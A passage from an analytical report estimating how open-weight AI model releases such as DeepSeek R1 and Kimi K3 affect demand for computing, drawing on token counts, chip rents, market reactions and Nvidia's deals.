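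A model can lose share without losing tokens. OpenRouter reports that use of other companies' models rose gently during the discounts. But its total traffic grew by an average of about 8 percent a week over the year to November 2026, so those models may have lost tokens they would otherwise have gained. In a thread about the results, OpenRouter attributed most of the increase in use of the discounted models to a combination of new tokens and share taken from competitors. The effect on total computing depends on how much of the increase came from each.

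The change in computing demand also depends on why the price fell. If OpenAI's 80 percent list-price cut for Luna came entirely from using less computing per token, the computing for Luna's tokens on OpenRouter rose about 2.8-fold. If none of the cut came from using less computing, it rose 13.8-fold, as much as the number of tokens. In either case, the net increase would be smaller if rival models needed less computing because use moved to Luna.

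### What would identify the effect of an open-weight release

Demirer and colleagues describe an ideal experiment that would give a new model to randomly chosen users and withhold it from others. To measure the effect on total demand, researchers would have to track each group's use of all models, including closed ones. A closed developer could run such an experiment with its own model, but published weights are available to everyone on the same day, so there is no group without access.

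Zhang and colleagues tried to use DeepSeek's releases of January 2025 as a natural experiment. They expected the models that were most expensive compared with DeepSeek's to face the strongest pressure to cut prices, which would have shown how customers respond to price cuts. But developers changed prices less often in the eight weeks studied than at other times. The researchers then applied the same method to 26 different eight-week periods. The results were similar throughout, and the DeepSeek period's result fell in the middle, so the method had measured the ordinary relationship between a model's price and its sales.

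A larger price response would have caused a different problem. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that open-weight models lower prices even for customers who never switch. If so, an open-weight release also affects companies that use only closed models, so they cannot serve as the unaffected comparison group.

A routing platform could still test whether lower prices create new use by offering randomly chosen customers a discount on every open-weight model and comparing their total use with that of other customers over several months. Because the discount would cover all open-weight models, switching between them would not count as growth. The platform would also see which closed models processed fewer tokens. It would need to find out whether customers had moved work from accounts elsewhere, perhaps by asking a sample of them for their full AI bills. The result would apply to customers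 of routing platforms, who switch more readily than most.

A cloud company could test whether a new open-weight model adds use or moves it from other models by offering the model to half of its business customers a few months before the rest, then comparing the two groups' total AI use. This would work best with customers who buy all their AI from that company and would not get the model elsewhere. The company could also measure computing directly by recording the chip time each request takes, which OpenRouter cannot do.

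Either test would have to run for a long time, because customers who already use AI take more than a month to make half of their adjustment to a new price, and a company that has to redesign its work may take years. Even a long test of a single model would measure only what that model added to a market that already had open-weight models, not how much computing the world would use if developers had never published any weights.

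## Market events and company conduct after major open releases

Investors and companies react to an open-weight release within days, while a controlled test of its effects would take months or years. Investors sell shares, and companies order chips, raise rents and turn customers away. Researchers can compare the dates of these actions with the release date.

Such a comparison measures the effect of the release only if nothing else moved the market at the same time. The kind of market also matters. A share price depends on the profits investors expect over many years, so a chipmaker's shares can fall because investors expect it to sell fewer chips or to earn less on each one. Chip orders and rents are closer to computing demand because someone is paying for the hardware, but a buyer may be stocking up and a tenant may leave a chip idle.

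### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

Share prices fell on Monday, January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek published R1's weights. Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value that day, or almost $600 billion. Energy stocks lost more than $40 billion, according to Axios. Investors feared that more efficient models would reduce demand for AI infrastructure, as Ji and Pedone recall in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Because R1 was already available and DeepSeek had described the low training cost of V3, its underlying model, in December, the fall followed a surge of attention more than any new information about computing.

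Energy shares are a better guide than chip shares to how much demand for computing investors expected. Nvidia's shares could have fallen because investors expected it to make less profit on each chip. Gas producers gain from data centers only by selling fuel to the power stations that supply them. Hart Energy reports that shares of companies producing mainly natural gas fell on January 27 and then recovered along with gas futures. Winter gas prices also depend on the weather, so the recovery does not prove that investors had changed their minds about AI.

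Within days of the release of DeepSeek's R1, J.P. Morgan teams covering technology, utilities and energy reviewed their forecasts. Arun Jayaram, an energy analyst at the bank, wrote that DeepSeek's lower cost would help the adoption of AI and that "ultimately more compute will be needed". He called the fall in gas stocks "too punitive". An unnamed technology expert consulted by the bank expected the use of AI agents to explode as costs came down. It was too early for any of these views to rest on new measurements of use. The expert was right about agents, which accounted for most of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2026, but models had also become much better at long tasks by then, so lower prices were only one possible cause.

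The day after the fall, Chevron and GE Vernova said they were building gas power plants beside data centers, with enough total capacity for 3 million homes. The announcement shows that two large firms did not drop their plans because of DeepSeek, but power plants take too long to plan for it to have been a response to extra demand from R1.

Chip orders in China looked like a more direct response. Fortune (2025), citing Reuters, reported in February that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had sharply increased their orders for Nvidia's H20 because of demand for DeepSeek's models. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, where it was the most advanced AI chip that US rules then allowed the company to sell. It has only about 15 percent of an H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision but reads its memory slightly faster, so it suits inference much better than training. Counting these orders in H100-equivalents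 would therefore understate what they added to China's capacity for running models.

In April, The Information reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia chips in the first three months of 2025. Two summaries of the report give different causes. According to MT Newswires' *Chinese Companies Ordered $16 Billion of Nvidia Chips* (2025), the buyers wanted to get ahead of a possible US ban. The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* links the orders to the DeepSeek boom that Reuters had described. Both causes may have contributed. The United States did restrict H20 sales that April, so the buyers had good reason to hurry, and any orders they placed early would have reduced orders in later quarters. But they also had their own models to run. Rental prices for H20s already in data centers would help separate the two causes, because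 a company with too many DeepSeek users has a reason to rent chips and a company building a reserve for later does not.

Alibaba announced in late February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The company sells access to DeepSeek's models, but it also trains its own Qwen models. It had probably been preparing a plan of that size before DeepSeek released R1.

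Ji and Pedone note that the largest technology companies have increased their AI investment since DeepSeek released R1. Morgan Stanley thinks the total could pass $1 trillion in 2027. Investors who expected R1 to make spending fall were wrong, but the increase doesn't show that R1 raised spending, which might have grown as fast or faster if DeepSeek had never published a model. Closed developers' sales were growing rapidly over the same period, which gave cloud companies a separate reason to build.

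### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on Friday, July 17, 2026, and said it would publish the weights by July 27. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 1.4 percent that day. Ji and Pedone describe K3 as adding to a sell-off already under way, especially in chip stocks. Investors had long worried about the cost of AI data centers and circular financing, in which companies fund their own customers. The Nasdaq moves by more than one percent on many ordinary days, so a fall of that size is little evidence of K3's effect.

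Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, which tracks chip and token prices, told Ji and Pedone that strong open models would put "pricing pressure on the frontier labs", a concern about profits. Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) reports that K3's low prices set off a sell-off in Chinese AI stocks and made investors around the world reconsider how profitable the best models would be. Rival AI developers buy or rent chips, so they would benefit if lower demand made computing cheaper. The fall in their shares therefore fits a fear of competition better than a fear of lower chip demand.

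Other investors were impressed that Moonshot had come so close to the American leaders with less computing. The saving was in training, which one company pays for once, but running K3 still takes expensive hardware. Max Weinbach of the research firm Creative Strategies told Ji and Pedone that the model needs server racks costing $4 million to $6 million each and "doesn't really change anything" about the economics of computing. Chipmakers could lose sales if developers need less computing for training, but they could also gain sales from a popular model like K3 that needs large servers to run.

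On July 19, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026) treats the pause as a sign of the limits Chinese companies face in serving customers worldwide. The pause shows that demand for K3 exceeded what Moonshot's chips could handle at the price it charged, but not how large that demand was, because a company with few chips reaches its limit early. Subscribers who pay a flat fee also have little reason to limit their use, and many people try a famous new model only once. While its chips were at capacity, the customers Moonshot turned away did not add to its computing use and instead waited, gave up or used another model.

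The halt to subscriptions and the fall in share prices both came before K3's weights were released on July 27. From July 17 until then, only Moonshot and any partners it had licensed could run K3, just as with a closed model. The halt therefore shows the appeal of a strong, cheap model, and customers might have rushed to it in the same way if Moonshot had planned to keep the weights private. Share prices may have fallen partly because of what investors expected to happen after the release, but no outside company had yet bought or rented chips to sell access to K3 using the published weights.

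The first effect that depended on publication came on July 27, when Willison (2026) found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter. Most charged the same $3 per million input tokens, so the price competition that economic theory predicts among sellers of identical weights had hardly begun. New hosts may have copied a familiar price. Servers large enough for K3 were also scarce, and some hosts may have had to pay Moonshot.

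### Why a developer short of chips publishes its weights

US export controls have limited Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips since 2022. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Scientific American that the laboratories "talk about it all the time". He thinks the shortage makes publishing weights more attractive to them but does not fully explain why they do it.

Publishing weights normally hurts a developer because other companies can sell the same model to people who would have paid the developer. When the developer's chips are full, it cannot serve those people anyway, so it loses little by letting someone else do it. The outside host buys or rents the hardware and bears the loss if it stands idle. An American host can also use chips that Moonshot is not allowed to import. Moonshot gains users and influence, and it can still sell access through its own service and subscriptions. If the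 developer later obtains more chips, publishing can hurt it again, because the hosts will still have the weights and will compete for customers it could then serve.

Moonshot promised on launch day to release the weights, two days before it stopped taking subscriptions. The release was therefore planned, not an emergency response to the overload, but the company may well have foreseen that demand would exceed its capacity. Politics may also have played a part. At a conference in Shanghai that month, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI.

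The effect of K3's open release on total computing depends on what its outside customers would have done if Moonshot had kept the weights. Moonshot would have filled its own chips either way. The customers it could not serve would have used another model or gone without, and only the computing used by those who would have gone without is entirely new. Releasing the weights also affects where the computing happens. An American company that uses K3 through an American host adds load to a US data center, while the same request to Moonshot might have run in China.

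K3's license lets Moonshot share in the income of companies that host the model. A "Model as a Service" business, meaning one that sells access to models, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. The threshold counts all revenue, not just sales of K3, so a large cloud company exceeds it even with only a handful of K3 customers. A start-up below the threshold can host the model without an agreement. The clause also does not cover a law firm that runs K3 on its own servers for its own contracts, because the firm does not sell access to it.

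The newsletter Interconnected notes that earlier Kimi licenses required large services to display the model's name but did not require hosts to make a deal. It adds that American companies have been signing the new agreements. Databricks, which offers several companies' models on its platform, describes the Kimi models in its terms of use as "proprietary models developed by Moonshot". Databricks customers may not use the models or their output to build a competing model.

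A payment to the developer keeps part of the margin that open weights would otherwise remove. If a host hands over a share f of its revenue and running the model costs k per token, the lowest price at which it breaks even is

k / (1 − f)

With an illustrative 25 percent payment, the price has to be a third higher than the cost. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers would use about 13 percent fewer tokens than if the host paid nothing. K3 would still be much cheaper than a closed model sold at the margins discussed earlier, but its release would add somewhat less computing than a release with no conditions.

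### Chip rents and occupancy

The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Rents would rise if open-weight releases were creating a large amount of new computing, because companies would compete for chips, but Epoch AI named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. OpenAI's president had testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic was reportedly doubling its spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. It had also agreed to rent a whole data center from xAI, with the capacity of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second one.

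Epoch AI added that demand for open-weight models "may also be surging", but did not estimate by how much. The timing favors Epoch AI's main explanation. Open-weight models handled only 11 percent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in April, and their share grew fivefold over the next four months, when much of the rise in rents had already happened. OpenRouter's customers moved to open-weight models earlier, but OpenRouter was then a small part of the market.

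Chip rents kept rising after May. On Nvidia's November 17 earnings call, finance chief Colette Kress said that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original rent and that rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60 percent since its launch, according to *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网.

Data on the A100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020, are more directly relevant to open-weight models. In *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, Ornn, which sells data on computing prices, found that 74 percent of the A100s that cloud companies offered on demand were rented on March 1, 2026, and 90 percent on September 1. The number on offer grew by 13 percent over the same six months, so the number rented grew by about 37 percent. Rents on the spot market, where customers hire chips without a long contract, rose by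 20 percent.

| Chip | Period | Rise in rent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips in general | January to May 2026 | about 30% | Epoch AI |
| A100, spot market | March to September 2026 | 20% | Ornn |
| B300 | Launch to November 2026 | more than 60% | 东方财富网 |
| Hopper chips, renewed leases | Original lease to renewal | up to 100% | 东方财富网 |

Ornn suggests that open-weight models might keep old chips in use because anyone who owns an old chip can look for a model that suits it, whereas the developer of a closed model decides which hardware it runs on. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, suits the A100. Ornn calculates that on fully used rented chips, a million output tokens from this model cost 12 cents on an A100, 15 cents on a B200 and 27 cents on an H100. With Llama 2 70B, an older model that uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token, the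 A100 is the most expensive of the three at 28 cents, compared with 26 cents on an H100 and 16 cents on a B200.

These figures are approximate. Ornn took the A100 and H100 results for gpt-oss-120b from different outside tests with different setups, and it estimated the A100's result for Llama 2 70B. The figures also assume that the chips are fully used. Allowing for changes in real traffic raises the cost of gpt-oss-120b on an A100 from 12 to 29 cents, though it is still lower than on the other chips. The argument also applies only to fairly small models, since K3's weights alone would fill 20 A100s.

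Ornn says it did not establish that open-weight demand caused the A100's higher occupancy or rent. A general shortage would produce the same pattern, because customers who cannot get a newer chip take an older one. The other rents in the table fit that explanation. A100 rents appear to have risen more slowly than rents for the chips in highest demand, but they should have risen faster if open-weight models had drawn customers to A100s in particular. This comparison is rough because the periods and types of contract differ. A better one would use records from a cloud company that can see what its tenants run, and would check whether A100s running open-weight models account for most of the increase.

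Occupancy also shows only that someone has rented the chip. A company that fears a shortage may rent chips before it needs them and leave them idle, just as Chinese companies may have stocked up on H20s. Occupancy can therefore be high during a shortage even when utilization is modest.

Prices for long rentals suggest that the market expects A100s to remain useful. Ornn puts the hourly price of a five-year A100 rental at 80 percent of the one-month price, compared with 44 to 60 percent for Hopper chips and 54 percent for the B200. The A100 would be more than 11 years old at the end of such a contract. These prices are analysts' estimates, not binding offers. If open-weight models do extend the life of old chips, they add capacity without new purchases, but the older chips are less energy-efficient. By the manufacturer's ratings, an A100 draws about 80 percent more power than an H100 for the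 same peak speed.

### Cheaper tokens and more expensive chips

Tokens became cheaper while chips became more expensive to rent. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, cites data from the business-payments company Ramp showing that its customers paid 41 percent less per token in September than in March. Kress said on Nvidia's call that token prices had fallen by nearly 60 percent since May. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

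The two trends are compatible. If w is the price of a unit of computing, c is the computing needed per token and m is the seller's margin as a share of the price, then a token costs

p = w × c / (1 − m)

Suppose the price per token, p, falls by 60 percent while the cost of a unit of computing, w, rises by 20 percent. Since p = wc / (1 − m), where c is computing per token and m is the seller's margin, c / (1 − m) must have fallen by two thirds. If margins stayed the same, each token needs a third as much computing as before. If computing per token stayed the same, a seller's 73 percent margin has fallen to 19 percent. If the number of tokens also tripled, total computing would be unchanged in the first case and would triple in the second.

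Average prices also fall when customers move to cheaper models or reuse cached input, which together explain most of the 2026 fall on OpenRouter.

Phillips reports that businesses' use of AI surged while their spending slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, said that the companies using AI the most were slowing their spending the fastest because a fairly cheap model now does much of the work. Slower spending does not necessarily reduce demand for chips, because customers who move from a closed model to an open-weight one sold near cost can spend less and still pay for more computing.

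Besides customers' payments, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers use investors' money to rent computing capacity, both for training and for sales they expect later. Phillips thinks rising costs and falling prices make lasting profits unlikely any time soon. If investors came to agree and stopped paying for expansion, rents could fall even while the number of tokens kept growing. Rents in 2026 therefore partly reflect investors' confidence in the closed developers.

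### What Nvidia gains from free models

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia made two large deals involving open models. It paid $6 billion to license technology from Poolside, an AI developer, and hired about 100 of Poolside's engineers, according to Liang (2026), *Nvidia bets on open models to lift GPU usage*. On September 3, it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Taha (2026), *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*. Nvidia was already the largest contributor to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. In Nvidia's announcement, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every developer's models and would not require Nvidia hardware.

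A chipmaker has a reason to give AI models away, because models and chips are complements. Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink, and a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. AI users pay for both a model and the chips it runs on. If competition removes the model developer's margin, users can afford more tokens, and generating them takes more chips. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, made this argument about the Hugging Face deal in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*. He expects more competition among models and cloud companies to leave more of the money with Nvidia.

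Nvidia also wants more customers. Ellerbroek estimates that about 70 percent of its revenue comes from seven companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. Several of them design their own chips. Anthropic already runs much of its work on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Epoch AI. A hospital or small inference provider that runs open-weight models will not design its own chips and will probably rent or buy Nvidia's.

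Nvidia can gain from open-weight models even if they don't increase total demand for computing. When a customer moves a job from Claude on Amazon's Trainium chip to Kimi K3 on Nvidia's B300, Nvidia gains work that Amazon loses. Total demand could even fall if K3 needs less computing for the job. Nvidia's support for open models is therefore good evidence that it expects them to help its own sales, but much weaker evidence that they increase total demand.

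The price of the two deals is also small for a company of Nvidia's size. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 25, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Together, the deals cost about 15 days of revenue. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 percent, the profit on some $25 billion in extra sales, about 6 percent of a year's data-center revenue at the latest pace, would pay for both. Nvidia could therefore find the deals worthwhile without expecting a large effect on chip demand. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at Forrester, pointed out that owning Hugging Face will also let Nvidia see which models are becoming popular weeks before the news reaches the technology press.

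Kress led Nvidia's November earnings call because Huang had resigned five days earlier over personal conduct, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). She argued that lower token prices had increased use and, in turn, demand for computing. As evidence, she said OpenRouter processed 35 times as many tokens per week as a year earlier and 3.5 times as many as three months earlier.

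The growth was real, but it overstates demand for chips, since most of OpenRouter's tokens are cached input and its customers' spending had hardly changed in the latest four weeks. Kress also gave no evidence that lower prices had caused the increase.

Nvidia had a strong interest in this interpretation. Roytburg's article had presented falling token prices as a threat to the case for building data centers, and investors who accept that view may stop lending to Nvidia's customers. Executives face legal penalties for misstating figures to investors, so Kress's numbers are probably accurate. But Kress could choose which numbers to present, and a chip seller will naturally choose those that suggest cheap tokens are good for chip sales.

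Nvidia's financial commitments are strong evidence of what it expects, because it would lose money if it were wrong. Its promised purchases from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, mainly for memory over several years. It also raised its forecast of revenue growth for the next fiscal year from 70 percent to about 75 percent, partly after checking whether customers had the money and the buildings to use what they ordered. These decisions show great confidence in demand for chips, but that confidence isn't specific to open-weight models, because Nvidia sells the same chips to companies that run closed ones. It has also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a planned data-center campus in Ohio, where the tenant will be OpenAI, whose leading models are closed.

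## Estimates of the share of world computing that open-weight models use

Nobody appears to have directly measured how much of the world's computing goes to open-weight models. Cloud companies know who rents their chips but often not which models those customers run, and self-hosting leaves no public record. The closest thing to a census is Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, launched in September 2026, which covers five American developers but does not separate their open-weight and closed work. It does not yet cover the Chinese laboratories that supply most of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

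Two calculations still put rough limits on the share. The upper limit is the world's total computing minus the computing that goes to other uses. The lower limit is the number of open-weight tokens that someone has counted, multiplied by the computing each one needs.

### What the largest developers leave for others

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s. Some were still in transit or waiting for installation. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of the year if chips take three months to go into service, or about 12 million if they take six. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, which supports the higher figure.

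The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for the five developers. The estimates cover research, training and inference.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's disclosure of its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimate of DeepMind's part |
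| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimate of the laboratory's part |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Chips in its Memphis data centers |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably running. That leaves almost 10 million for everyone else.

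The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, which disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that power into a number of chips, using the mix of chip models that Nvidia had sold and the power each one draws. As a check, it also divides OpenAI's reported spending on computing by typical rental prices, which gives 1.64 million chips, close to the first estimate.

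The DeepMind estimate depends much more on judgment. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Google has said that about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business. The researchers assumed that DeepMind's models used 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent of the total. They had no direct figures for either percentage. They also guessed how Meta divides its chips between its AI laboratory and the systems that choose posts and advertisements, and call that estimate "pretty rough".

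The five developers' combined share is therefore uncertain, but it was probably below half. A six-month installation delay would raise the share by reducing the world total, though it would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta. All of these figures count chips available to a developer, whether or not they were in use.

### Other users of the remaining computing

Open-weight models share the remaining 10 million H100-equivalents with many other uses, three of which can be roughly estimated from Epoch AI's figures. Meta's recommendation and advertising systems used about 0.8 million. Google's internal work outside DeepMind, which includes advertising, maps and translation, used about 0.7 million. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that the OpenAI estimate probably leaves out, and these may have added up to 0.4 million. Subtracting all three leaves about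 8 million, or half of the world's running capacity.

Half is still far too high an estimate of open-weight models' share. The 8 million also included chips used by smaller developers of closed models, by Amazon and Microsoft for their own AI work, and by customers who rent them to generate images and video, study proteins or train robots. Google Cloud rents out a large number of chips, but deducting them all would count some twice, because Anthropic is one of its customers.

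The 8 million also excludes some open-weight computing, because OpenAI and Meta have published weights too. If all the computing Meta Superintelligence Labs used at the end of 2025 had gone to open-weight models, which is very unlikely, the upper limit would rise from 50 to 56 percent.

### From tokens to chips

The lower figure starts with OpenRouter, because it publishes the fullest token counts. At two operations per active parameter for each token, and 989 trillion operations per second for an H100 at 16-bit precision, the number of chips needed is

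H100s = (tokens per second × active parameters × 2) ÷ (989 trillion × utilization)

In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund writes that OpenRouter handled about 250 trillion tokens a month in the summer of 2026, more than half of them on Chinese open-weight models. If open-weight models processed 150 trillion of those tokens, using 37 billion active parameters for each, as DeepSeek V3 does, a month's processing would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. That would need 14,000 H100s at 30 percent utilization, or 85,000 at 5 percent. These utilization rates are illustrative, since providers do not publish theirs.

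Both the traffic and the models have changed since then. 宋 (2026), in *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%*, calculated from OpenRouter's data that the platform handled 252 trillion tokens in the week of November 23 to 29. With an open-weight share of 78 percent, that is about 195 trillion open-weight tokens a week, or 850 trillion a month. Two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled 113.5 trillion of the week's tokens. This model has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, according to DeepSeek (2026). The larger V4 Pro, which DeepSeek has been phasing out, uses 49 billion, according to DeepSeek's comparison of its models.

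| Open-weight traffic on OpenRouter | Active parameters per token | H100s at 30% utilization | H100s at 5% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026, 150 trillion tokens a month | 37 billion | 14,000 | 85,000 |
| November 2026, 850 trillion a month | 8 billion | 17,000 | 100,000 |
| November 2026, 850 trillion a month | 49 billion | 110,000 | 640,000 |
| November 2026, with most input cached | 8 billion for input, 16 billion for output | 1,900 | 11,000 |

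From the first row to the second, tokens increase more than fivefold but chips increase by only about a fifth, because the newer model does much less arithmetic per token.

The last row allows for caching. In November, agents on OpenRouter used 94 input tokens for each output token, and 91 percent of those input tokens were cached, which leaves about 8.5 new input tokens for each output token. If cached tokens needed no arithmetic, the work would fall to about a ninth of the amount in the second row. Franzen (2026) reported in VentureBeat that DeepSeek charges a fiftieth as much for a cached input token as for a new one, which supports a large reduction.

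The estimate in the last row is probably too low, however. Cached text still takes up memory, and the model has to read it to generate each new token. The two-operations rule leaves out that work, which grows with the length of the text. Chips that spend most of their time moving stored data also do little arithmetic, so agent traffic probably belongs nearer the 5 percent column. On the other hand, an H100 runs twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so providers that use 8-bit precision need half as many chips at the same utilization.

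Customer spending provides a check that requires no assumptions about parameters or caching. Asplund estimates OpenRouter's revenue at $140 million a year as of July. OpenRouter charges a fee of about 5 percent, which implies that customers were spending roughly $2.8 billion a year. If a quarter of that went to open-weight models, as in November, and providers spent all of it on renting H100s at $2 an hour, they could rent about 40,000 year-round. The calculation combines figures from two months and leaves out free use, which providers pay for themselves.

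SemiAnalysis tested Kimi K3 on real servers doing agent work with caching, which provides another check. At the test's highest throughput, 41,000 B300 chips, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents, could process all of OpenRouter's open-weight tokens if they all ran on K3. Most of those tokens run on models with far fewer active parameters, so OpenRouter's open-weight traffic probably needs tens of thousands of H100-equivalents, well under 1 percent of the 16 million running at the end of 2025. The current share would be smaller because the world's capacity has grown since then.

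### From one platform to the whole market

OpenRouter handles a small part of the world's open-weight tokens. The open-weight models on OpenRouter process about 28 trillion tokens a day, while Fireworks alone reports more than 40 trillion a day on models that its customers have adapted. China's national totals are larger still, but official bodies disagree about them.

China's National Data Administration counted 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026 (Xinhua, *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발*, 2026). For June 2026, the CCID institute, a research body under the industry ministry, gives more than 175 trillion (IT之家, *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量*, 2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology gives about 500 trillion for the same month (金融界, *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍*,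 2026).

The reason for the gap is unclear. The academy describes its June figure as nearly four times the level of December 2025, which implies a starting point of about 130 trillion, not far from the Data Administration's 100 trillion. The two counts therefore differ mostly in their growth over the first half of 2026. The Data Administration's figure rose by about 40 percent in the first quarter, and the same growth in the second would have brought it to just under 200 trillion in June, close to the CCID figure. *从1000亿到500万亿* (李, 2026) reports that speakers at a Chinese supercomputing conference in November used the higher number.

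Neither total counts only open-weight tokens, because Chinese companies also sell closed models. The totals also don't show how much of the input came from a cache. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) notes that agents read the same context repeatedly, so a rising count partly reflects longer and more repetitive requests.

This estimate assumes that the world runs between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion open-weight tokens a day. The lower figure is not much above the total for OpenRouter and Fireworks' adapted models. The higher figure would require most of China's 500 trillion tokens to be open-weight and other countries to run about as many again. At 8 billion active parameters, 30 percent utilization and no caching, this traffic would need 62,000 to 620,000 H100s, or 0.4 to 4 percent of the capacity running at the end of 2025. At 5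 percent utilization, it would need 2 to 23 percent. Assuming caching at the low end and 49 billion active parameters at the high end widens the full range to between 7,000 and 23 million H100s. The upper figure is more than the world had at the end of 2025.

China's computing capacity rules out the most extreme combinations of assumptions. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) reports that the country had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing in June 2026. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, so this equals 2.2 million H100s if the ministry counts 16-bit operations and 1.1 million if it counts 8-bit ones. Running 500 trillion tokens a day with 49 billion active parameters at 5 percent utilization would take more than 11 million H100s. Either the models are smaller, utilization is higher, most of the tokens come from a cache, or the token count is too high.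 Xinhua also reports that China's computing facilities were 71.4 percent utilized, but that measures how much of a facility is in use, not how much arithmetic its chips do.

If the world's capacity grew threefold a year, as Epoch AI expected, it reached about 28 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. China's AI computing for all purposes would then be roughly 4 to 8 percent of the total. Outside China, open-weight models run at inference providers, at large cloud companies and on private servers, but only the inference providers publish much about their traffic. A few percent of the world's computing is therefore a reasonable estimate for open-weight inference. A share above 10 percent would require larger models, poorly used chips or self-hosting on a scale nobody has recorded.

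OpenRouter's 78 percent open-weight share is not a reliable estimate for all the world's inference, because its customers are unusually willing to switch models and its records do not include ChatGPT's subscribers. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, found that open-weight models had 69.1 percent of the tokens that OpenRouter attributed to named models, but wrote that they "still represent a fraction of overall inference".

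Token share also does not measure share of computing. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* counts input and output tokens equally and excludes requests that customers keep private.

### Computing used to train open-weight models

Training adds to these figures, but developers disclose little about it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s in 2024, using about twice as much computing as OpenAI had used for GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's documentation. Meta trained a later model, Llama 4 Behemoth, on 32,000 H100s but never released it. A plan to publish weights can therefore add to computing demand even if the model is never released.

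Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, and developers of open-weight models probably work similarly. Meta's AI laboratory had about 250,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, when the open-weight Llama was its main model family. World capacity tripled during 2025, so it was probably about 5 million H100-equivalents at the start of that year, and Meta's laboratory had around 5 percent of it. The estimate for Meta could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and it includes computing used to run the models in Meta's own products. Still, Meta alone may have used a larger share of the world's computing than all of OpenRouter's open-weight traffic uses now.

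Meta had about four times as much capacity for its laboratory a year later, but it has not disclosed how much went to models it meant to publish. There are no comparable estimates for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. The CCID institute reports that China's AI systems now process more data for inference than for training. This does not show which takes more computing, because training on a token requires about three times as many operations as reading it during inference.

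Reflection AI, an American start-up that has promised to publish its models' weights, is renting chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. At the same price, Reflection would get about 46,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as many as all of OpenRouter's open-weight traffic may need.

### A growing share for Anthropic and OpenAI

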